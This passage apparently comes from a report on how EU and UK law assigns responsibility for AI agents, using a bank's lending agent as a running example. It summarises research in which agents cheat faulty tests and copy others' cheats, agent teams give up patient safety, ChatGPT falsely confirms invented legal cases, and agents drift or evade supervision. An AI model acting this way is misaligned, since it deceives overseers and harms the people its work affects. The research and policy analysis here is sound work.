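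As the deployer, the bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the agent. Before first using the agent, it must also assess how the agent could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties apply only to the bank's business in the EU, so the Act doesn't protect a British applicant who sends in the same form.

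If the bank renamed the agent and offered it as its own, the bank would become the provider. If the bank dropped the vendor and had its loan officers paste applications into a general assistant, its role would depend on how the assistant's developer had advertised it. The bank would be the provider if the developer had consistently excluded high-risk uses, and probably only a deployer if the developer had advertised the assistant for all uses.

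The vendor can avoid nearly all of its duties for a while by selling the agent before 2 December 2027 and leaving its design unchanged. But developers regularly retire their models, so the vendor will probably have to replace the underlying model before long, and that could well count as a significant change.

AI agents sold without a specific purpose face the same uncertainty as general assistants. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that, according to EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the Act covers agents mainly as general-purpose AI systems, and its transparency rules for generative AI also apply to them. Commission staff are still assessing the new risks that agents pose.

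### Where the Act relies on people

Although the Act is mainly product regulation, parts of it depend on individuals. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule its output and stop it. In the example, the vendor has to make the agent's reasons clear enough for the loan officer to question them. The bank, which must assign the overseers under Article 26, has to give the officer enough time to do so.

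The Act's rules on human oversight are strictest where the police or other authorities use AI to identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An individual must also sign the declaration that a high-risk system complies, giving their name and position.

None of these people needs a licence or a regulator's approval. If the loan officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the authorities can fine the bank but not the officer. The person who signs the declaration signs on the company's behalf, and the Act doesn't make them personally responsible for the declaration's accuracy.

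Developers of the most capable models must also divide up responsibility internally if they sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles the responsibilities map that a British bank draws up for its regulator, but the Code creates no personal duty like the one TSB's chief information officer breached.

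The original AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support their staff's understanding, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones. The separate requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems be competent will apply to the bank's loan officers from December 2027.

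## What happens to risk tiers when AI agents are combined?

The bank's lending agent came with a stated purpose, but a firm can also build its own system from agents it bought for other jobs. The combined system can do something none of the agents' makers intended, and so fall into a risk tier they didn't plan for.

### Three office agents that assess loans

Suppose the bank drops the vendor and connects three cheaper agents. One reads documents and copies figures, such as the monthly pay on a payslip. Another queries credit agencies' files on borrowers and returns the records without scoring them. The third writes and sends letters. Their makers sell them to offices of every kind. None of the three is high-risk alone, because copying figures, fetching records and sending letters aren't on the Act's list.

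A bank employee then tells the letter agent to collect the results from the other two and send each applicant the right letter. To choose between an offer and a refusal, the agent has to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay. Assessing creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use, so without intending to, the bank now runs a high-risk system.

Under Article 25 the bank probably becomes the provider of that system and has to do the conformity assessment. But the employee may see the instruction as office administration and never tell the compliance department, and the makers won't hear about it either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen the gaps in what model developers, system providers and deployers know. Here the bank knows how it connected the agents but not how each one works, while each maker knows only its own product.

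*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the Act's division between providers and deployers collapses when a system consists of several agents. That seems too strong for this bank, which chose all three agents and connected them itself. The argument is more convincing when the agents belong to different firms, as with the payslip checker that a fourth firm ran for the bank's original vendor. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* also treats agents controlled by one provider and agents that interact across company boundaries as separate problems.

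### Counting the combinations

A cautious regulator might want firms to test every combination before using it. If the bank has ten agents, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible selections, of which 1,013 contain two or more agents. An eleventh agent raises that number to 2,036, because it can join each of the 1,013 existing combinations and also pair with each of the original ten agents.

Most possible combinations of agents never occur. An agent that books meeting rooms has no reason to exchange data with one that checks foreign payments. If ten agents form a chain in which each passes its work only to the next, the chain has just 45 unbroken stretches of two or more agents, and the bank may only ever run the whole chain. The large number of possible combinations is therefore a weak argument against product regulation.

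The count also leaves out more important details, such as the order in which the agents work, their instructions and the accounts they can open. The three office agents are much less dangerous if the letter agent only drafts letters for staff to send.

If staff set up every connection by hand, the bank can list and assess the combinations it uses. A coordinating agent makes this harder because it may choose different helpers for each task, which would leave a list drawn up before launch incomplete.

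### Faroldi's case against assessing agents as products

Faroldi, who directs a research centre at the University of Pavia and helped with the EU's Code of Practice, argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) that the problem is more fundamental than missing information. In Faroldi's view, product regulation needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate, and a general agent has none of these.

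People buy a general agent because it does whatever they need. Its maker could declare its purpose as "helping users", but that is too broad to identify any particular risk, and a narrower purpose would misdescribe the product.

An agent's possible misuses also have no clear limit, because it can chain actions in ways its developer never anticipated. Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways, with a coding agent, which can do almost anything a computer can.

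Probabilities are unreliable because the agent changes its surroundings as it works. Once it has sent an email or made a payment, it is no longer in the situation the developer tested.

Faroldi doesn't think better data or more careful testing can solve this, because it follows from the agent's generality. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't solve it either. Developers reduce risks largely by filtering what goes into a model and what comes out, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. The bank's three agents are an example, since no filter would stop a request to copy a figure, fetch a file or write a polite letter.

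The point about misuse is weaker than it looks, though, because the Act asks providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which doesn't require a list of every possible sequence of actions. A firm that gives an agent access to a bank account can foresee that the agent might pay the wrong person, whatever steps lead there, and can limit the size of payments. *Mind The Gap* makes a similar mistake when it treats all of an agent's intermediate actions as unforeseeable because nobody can predict the exact steps.

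### Agents in closed settings

Faroldi makes an exception for agents in sufficiently closed settings, such as a coding agent in a sealed test environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. In these settings, an assessor can calculate risk for the agent and its environment together. One method measures how far the agent's performance falls short of an ideal agent's. The other adds up the agent's violations of set rules, weighted by their probability.

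The bank could use the second method on its three agents. Suppose it runs them on 10,000 old applications, and they fetch the wrong person's credit file 4 times and leave out the reason for a refusal 20 times. The probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.002. If the bank considers a wrong file ten times as serious as a missing reason, the risk score is 0.0004 × 10 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.006 per application. The bank could set a maximum score and repeat the test after every change.

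This exception covers many commercial agents, including the lending agent that the bank originally bought, because they do one job with a fixed set of tools. A firm can also close a setting by taking away access the agent doesn't need. Faroldi's argument therefore applies mainly to general assistants with wide access, and for those it is strong. Faroldi would address legal norms to such agents directly.

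However, combining agents can reopen a closed setting, because each agent is part of the others' environment. If the fourth firm puts a new model behind its payslip checker, the lending agent's environment changes even though its own software does not, and the old risk score no longer applies. Someone therefore has to keep the whole combination closed. The bank can do this for agents it runs itself, but for an outside agent it would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce changes and allow new tests.

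### Agents that change after the assessment

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), EU law already applies to AI agents based on what they do. The paper describes nine common types of agent and the laws that each type's actions trigger. For example, an agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it starts assessing creditworthiness.

They advise providers to begin with an inventory of everything the agent does to the outside world, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the three office agents, the entry "decides which letter an applicant receives" would reveal the credit assessment that the makers' descriptions leave out. But someone has to draw up the inventory for the three agents together. Nannini and colleagues note that the international guidance on assessing an AI system's impact has no method for an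 agent that delegates work to other agents, so an assessor may overlook people affected only by those other agents.

Their most severe conclusion concerns drift, meaning gradual changes in an agent's behaviour after its assessment. An agent that chooses among documented tools or adapts to the current conversation is still the product the provider assessed, as long as the provider foresaw and tested this. An agent whose model keeps learning from customers' data may have undergone a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that slowly builds up memories, finds new uses for its tools or develops ways to avoid supervision. EU product law depends on identifying an event, such as a software update, that turned the product into a new one, but in this case there may not be one.

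A provider that can't trace this drift can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't comply with the Act. They wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but lawmakers have since postponed them.

The conclusion applies only to drift the provider can't trace, and a provider can make drift easier to trace. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, comparing its behaviour with the original results, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set limit. The bank could do this for its own agents by replaying the same 10,000 applications every month, but it couldn't copy the memory of an agent that another firm runs. Nannini and colleagues also admit that researchers have no mature way to evaluate drift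 in systems of several agents, so for now providers may be safest if the high-risk agents they sell don't keep memories between cases.

### Regulating the agent in charge

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to move towards the "orchestration layer", the software that divides a task among several agents, passes information between them, checks their results and may stop for human approval. This is a sensible place to look for hidden high-risk uses. If the bank had a coordinating agent, its instructions would include deciding on loans, even though the helpers' instructions might not. The bank could also record and stop everything from there.

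Hacker and Holweg consider creating a new legal category for "base agents", which firms could build into many different systems. One example is an agent that evaluates people, which customers could use for hiring, university admissions or medical triage. Another is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A coordinating agent might also qualify, because its mistakes can spread to every agent it supervises.

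The main argument given for the new category is that dealing with a risk once, at the source, is cheaper than having every customer do it. The software around a model can also add dangers that the model's developer never assessed. A base agent might run on a model too small for the Act's upper tier, and some base agents, like the one that updates laptops, don't fit any use on the high-risk list.

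However, they argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and that another set of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. Laws on cybersecurity and liability also cover some of the danger. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, which is hard to reconcile with their call for a fundamental shift in oversight.

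Relying on model developers to foresee what happens between agents is a weak point, because a developer with thousands of business customers can't see which agents a particular bank has connected. According to *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), the Code of Practice acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether developers are responsible for them.

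Some of Hacker and Holweg's smaller proposals would help sooner. One is a fixed schedule for human checks on high-risk agents, with written records. Another would require model developers to help customers who become providers by changing an agent's purpose.

### Safety in teams of agents

Separate rules for coordination make more sense if agents behave differently together than alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team in which a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All the agents in each team ran on the same model, and the experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models.

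One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget paid for treating only 14, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

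Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's team result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

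The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the software, tested the finished product less often and were less likely to fix problems they noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the product, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

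Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, though the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement, in which the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone, raised the share by 32 points.

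These results cover one company's models, on tasks where the less safe team also saved money. The safety lead was an AI agent, which could not lose a licence or be fined. It helped because it was assigned to check the whole product and had the power to correct it. In the bank's system, no agent is assigned to check whether the refusals as a whole are fair.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether they pick up bad behaviour from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

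When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared file that showed other agents' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. Agents also kept cheating when they moved to a new problem with an empty file, where 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file.

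Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% of agents when the honest ones kept quiet and 12% when they posted warnings.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems that honest code couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates in ordinary office work could be much lower. But an assessor who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%, which is a poor guide to how it behaves once it can read other agents' work. A conformity assessment that tested each agent separately would miss the same effect.

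### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal, whereas agents from different firms often serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

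In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, so an agent had to move another patient's routine appointment. With Opus 5, a single agent succeeded for 84.3% of urgent patients and separate agents for 70.5%. Even in scenarios that spread the facts about a patient over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom the separate agents failed. Better instructions, such as not sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%.

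The remedies differed by setting. When agents placed group food orders or booked trips together, letting only a lead agent confirm the order made almost no difference. Blocking confirmation until the agent had read its unread messages worked much better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had ignored someone's request, this rule fixed 73.1% of them, while simply trying again fixed 45.5%. Lawmakers therefore couldn't just require every team of agents to have a lead. Separate agents also have no lead unless somebody has the authority to appoint one.

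### Who pays when a combination does harm

Some harmful combinations will get past any assessment, and the people they hurt may seek compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

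Suppose a company sells clinics a booking system that includes another firm's triage agent, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because the system delayed an urgent appointment. The directive divides the liability like this:

- The maker of the booking system is liable if the system was defective, even if the fault was in a part it bought.
- The maker of the triage agent is also liable if its agent was defective and made the whole system defective, provided that the system's maker put the agent in or agreed to the connection.
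- The patient can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law, unless the other is a small software firm and their contract rules this out.
- The triage agent's maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the booking system or from instructions that the system's maker gave.

Product liability handles combinations better than risk tiers do, because nobody has to list the combinations in advance and the court only has to examine the one that caused the injury. A system can be defective even when every part works as its maker promised, and then the maker of the whole pays alone. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A clinic that connected three agents itself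 might count as the manufacturer, since the directive includes organisations that make a product for their own use.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult with software. A court can presume that the product was defective if its maker withholds evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Smith, summarizing *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describes a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement as strong evidence of a defect. That requirement won't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, so patients won't be able to rely on it for the first year.

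Hacker and Holweg cite liability law as one reason not to rush into new rules for agents. But the EU's Product Liability Directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If the bank's agents wrongly refuse an applicant, the loss is purely financial, and the applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law.

The directive's division between a part and the whole also assumes that somebody made the whole. When agents that belong to different people interact, as the researchers' agents did over the computing budget, nobody has made the whole. If such an interaction injured someone, the victim would have to show that one particular agent was defective, even if each agent had done what its owner asked.

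## Can a named person in the firm that uses an AI agent answer for it?

When AI agents from different firms cause harm together, it can be hard to tell who combined them. British financial regulators avoid this problem by starting with the firm that uses the agent. A bank already has a senior manager in charge of each part of its business, and the regulators expect that manager to answer for any AI agent used there, whoever built it.

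### Old rules for new software

The UK has no special rules for AI in finance. The FCA and the PRA rely on the Senior Managers Regime and on general rules such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the regulators, opened an inquiry in February 2025 into whether this was enough. The regulators told the MPs that existing rules gave sufficient protection and that the regulators dealt with AI problems as they occurred. The committee's report of 20 January 2026, summarised by the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), concluded that they were not doing enough. Many witnesses had complained that they couldn't tell what the regulators expected of senior managers whose firms used AI. The committee wanted practical guidance by the end of 2026, including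 on how much assurance a manager should have before relying on an AI system.

David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the committee that senior managers should be able to show they had understood and controlled the risks in their areas. He saw no need for a new senior post dedicated to AI. Regulation Tomorrow reports that in April the Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see" and pointed to the principles for managing models that it had given banks in 2023.

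HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) describes the main objection from industry, that managers shouldn't have to answer for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA thinks it reasonable to expect them to understand the systems. Taken literally, the objection would also excuse managers from answering for much of modern banking, since few chief executives could explain how their bank prices a complicated derivative. The objection is stronger when even the system's developer may be unable to answer a manager's questions. TSB's chief information officer could have asked the bank's supplier whether its tests were finished, and the supplier knew the answer. But if a manager asks whether a language model will treat next month's applicants as it treated last month's, the developer may not know.

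### A model that changes every week

A week after the committee reported, the FCA's reviewer raised the same difficulty in a speech to firms testing AI products, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). Mills said regulators had designed their rules for systems that changed occasionally, behaved predictably and were clearly one firm's responsibility. Mills then asked what "reasonable steps" would look like when a model updates weekly, contains parts the manager doesn't control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives.

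The developer can update the model, the vendor can rewrite the lending agent's instructions, and the fourth firm can replace its payslip checker. The manager in charge of consumer lending at the bank that bought the agent approves none of these changes and may not hear about them. The FCA discussed technology risks with around 140 firms in 2025, and MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA found firms struggling to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk rules. Members of TheCityUK, a lobby group for the financial industry, asked for clarity about these cases, where the supply chain is complex and includes unregulated technology companies.

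Weekly updates are a problem because checking each version takes time. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 applications a day without a loan officer, and 1% of its decisions break the bank's lending policy. An update raises this to 3%. An officer who rechecks 100 random decisions a day and spots every mistake should find about one on a normal day and three a day after the update. But chance alone produces three or more on about 8% of normal days, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. After five days the expected totals are 5 and 15, and the change is obvious. By then the agent has made about 100 more bad decisions than usual, and the next update has arrived.

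The manager can avoid this by running old applications through each new version before it goes live. On 10,000 of them, the new version should make about 300 mistakes instead of 100, and no customer is affected. The bank needs advance notice of changes, a vendor that keeps the old version running during the test, and enough loan officers to take over if the new version fails. A manager who arranged all this would have a good defence, judging by the TSB case.

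The manager is therefore accountable for behaviour the bank does not control, but the bank does control whether to use the agent. Holding the manager accountable is fair as long as the bank can realistically refuse to use it. A small lender can't dictate terms to a developer with thousands of business customers, and the developer will eventually retire the old version whatever the lender wants. The only reasonable step may then be to stop using the agent, which gets harder the more the lender depends on it.

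### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA published the full Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), in July. It drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing framework was sound. No firm had argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability, though firms may simply prefer rules they know.

Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human still does. At the first level the person is an operator who uses AI as a tool, and at the fifth an observer who watches it work. Mills thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous, and most of the agents that firms are now trying out have a limited job and a human supervisor. The lending manager's position changes considerably between the levels, particularly on three of the five conditions for holding a named person responsible.

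| Human role | What happens at the bank | Competence | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | An officer asks the agent to summarise a bank statement | Knowledge of lending is enough | The officer can compare the summary with the statement | Complete |
| 2. Collaborator | Officer and agent work through an application together | Lending, plus some experience of the agent's mistakes | The officer sees most of the steps | Complete |
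| 3. Consultant | The agent recommends and the officer decides | The officer must be able to challenge a recommendation | The agent's stated reasons, but not its messages to other agents | Complete on paper, weaker if officers rarely disagree |
| 4. Approver | The agent prepares the decision and the letter, and the officer authorises them | The manager also needs people who can test the agent | Mostly summaries and statistics | Depends on how much time officers have |
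| 5. Observer | The agent grants and refuses loans within set limits | The manager needs people who can set the limits and test every new version | Logs and samples, after the decision | Can switch the agent off, but only after customers have had their answers |

Independence is weak at all five levels because the manager runs the business that profits from the agent. It probably gets weaker at the higher levels. A bank that has dismissed half its loan officers, for example, can't return to human decisions for a month while someone investigates a fault, so a manager who wants to switch the agent off has to argue for suspending lending.

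The personal penalty is the same on paper at every level, but regulators will find it harder to impose at the higher levels. Mills considers the regime effective at the first three levels, more complicated at the fourth and under real pressure at the fifth. At the fifth level, an AI system could make a decision for which the regulator can identify no responsible person, or over which nobody could have exercised meaningful control. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, and at that level a manager might truthfully say that nobody knows what those steps are.

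The bank's lending agent is officially at level 3, because it recommends and the loan officer decides. An officer with 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the bank doubles the load, the officer has four minutes and will probably accept most recommendations after a glance. The agent would then be operating at level 4 in practice, although its software and the bank's paperwork are unchanged. To know the true level, a manager has to look at how long officers take and how often they disagree with the agent.

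Mills sees reason for optimism because future models may be easier to explain and better testing tools may help managers check models that other companies supply. In the meantime, the Review recommends that the FCA clarify what "reasonable steps" means for AI, and that firms keep testing a system after launch, with controls that detect when it operates outside its expected limits.

### The autumn guidance

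The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) concentrates on consumer protection, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to keep working when something fails, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also sees a danger in depending too much on AI suppliers.

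Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the FCA's findings as a timely reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls (Actuarial Post, *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Other lawyers expect the FCA to follow up the failings it found at more than 200 firms with closer supervision and enforcement (Law360, *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*).

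If both criticisms are right, managers could face penalties under a standard that nobody has explained. Examples help with easy cases, such as launching an untested lending agent, which everyone can agree is poor practice. They help much less with a manager who tested the agent in March, received four updates by May and tested two of them. Regulators usually settle such cases through enforcement, and the TSB fine came five years after the failure. At that pace, a manager might learn in 2031 what would have been reasonable in 2026. The PRA's promise to judge without hindsight gives managers some protection, but no guidance on how to act in the meantime.

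In November the regulator addressed agents specifically. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the main message for firms is that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) suggests that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisors can keep up with the technology. The Senior Managers Regime partly avoids this problem because the manager is inside the firm and can react to an update the same day, whereas a supervisor may not visit until a year later.

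### Harm that no manager is in charge of

A named manager can only answer for their own firm. Mills warns that lenders using similar models could all withdraw from the same group of customers at once. Each bank's manager might have tested the agent carefully and found a small, defensible drop in lending to, say, self-employed people. Those customers would then be unable to borrow from anyone, even though no manager had done anything wrong. Only a regulator that can see all the banks could notice this, so Mills wants the FCA to monitor the whole system. The Treasury can also bring critical suppliers under direct supervision.

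The other gap concerns AI that people use without a bank. About 26% of people in the Review's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, often without realising that the usual compensation routes wouldn't apply. The regime covers firms that carry out regulated activities, and a developer whose assistant discusses pensions may not be one of them. If it isn't, no senior manager answers to the FCA for that conversation. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months.

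### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers who file court documents are a simpler test of personal responsibility than bank managers. They are qualified, they can look up every case they cite, and nobody can make them file a document they haven't checked. A court can fine them, and their regulator can end their careers. They meet the five conditions about as well as anyone does.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in a federal court in New York. Steven Schwartz, one of the claimant's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research and got six cases that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, it replied that they were. Schwartz wasn't licensed to appear in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca's signature was supposed to be a safeguard, but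 it provided no check because he had relied on Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, around 800 of them from American courts. The penalties have grown too. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a prison case over invented citations, which one had added using ChatGPT and the other two had failed to check. A federal court in Oregon has since made a lawyer pay about $110,000 in sanctions and costs.

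English judges have taken a similar position. In a June 2025 High Court claim against a Qatari bank, the claimant's solicitor had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used AI. The court held that lawyers must check such material themselves, wherever it comes from, and warned that the worst cases could lead to prosecution.

Manasco thought that fines and embarrassment had not worked, since the cases kept coming. The tenfold rise in Charlotin's count seems to support this but overstates the trend, because Charlotin began collecting in 2025 and added older cases later, opponents now know to look for invented citations, and many more lawyers use AI than in 2023. Many of the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. A more useful figure would be the share of AI-assisted filings that contain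 invented cases, but nobody knows how many filings used AI. Sanctions may well have made most lawyers more careful, but they clearly haven't made all of them check their citations, even though checking one takes a few minutes and the risk has been well known since 2023.

The fines failed because most of the lawyers in these cases believed the citations were real, and a fine can't deter someone who thinks they have nothing to hide. A fine could only persuade them to make a habit of checking everything, which is a lot to ask when most of what they check turns out to be correct.

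### Decisions reserved for licensed people

Some American states have gone further and prohibited AI from making certain decisions without a licensed professional. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025. Its law lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

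California has had a similar rule for health insurance since January 2025. An insurer may use AI to process claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such refusals individually and use independent judgement.

Arizona's wording deals with the kind of problem that the news organisation ProPublica reported at the insurer Cigna in 2023. According to ProPublica, a Cigna system flagged claims for refusal in bulk so that company doctors could sign them off. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. The software was much simpler than a modern AI agent, but every refusal had a licensed doctor's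 name on it. A law that reserves a decision for a professional therefore achieves little unless it also gives the professional enough time to make the decision.

These laws also raise the question of purpose again. Illinois can easily stop a company from selling an "AI therapist", but it is harder to say whether a general assistant that talks to an anxious person is providing therapy. A regulator would probably look at how the developer describes the assistant, much as the European Commission does under the AI Act.

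### How often do people catch the mistakes?

At levels 3 and 4 of Mills's scale, safety depends on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. Several research groups have tested whether professionals do notice by giving them bad advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 46%, even though the most experienced could evidently read the images.

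Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who got advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73% for their reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. So training didn't remove the effect, although the trial was small and didn't include untrained doctors for comparison.

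People may check an AI's work less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality in judging CVs, and those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. A loan officer's approval is therefore most useful while the agent is mediocre, and least useful once the agent is good enough for the bank to want level 4.

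Supervisors can also lose the skill they need. After four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out growths during bowel examinations, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found growths fell from 28% to 22%. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, so something else may have caused the drop.

Most of these researchers planted far more errors than people meet at work, and the participants had no licence at stake. Real consequences should make people more careful, though the lawyers had a lot at stake and still missed invented cases. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the actions it asks permission for. Most of those actions were probably fine, but someone who approves almost every request is unlikely to study each one closely.

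The lending manager can test how well the officers catch errors. Airport security managers do this with screeners by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A bank could plant 50 wrong recommendations a month among the agent's real ones. If officers catch only 20, the manager knows that roughly 60% of such errors get through, and can reduce the workload, improve the agent or stop calling the officers a safeguard. Banks could do this now, without better models or clearer guidance.

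### The moral crumple zone

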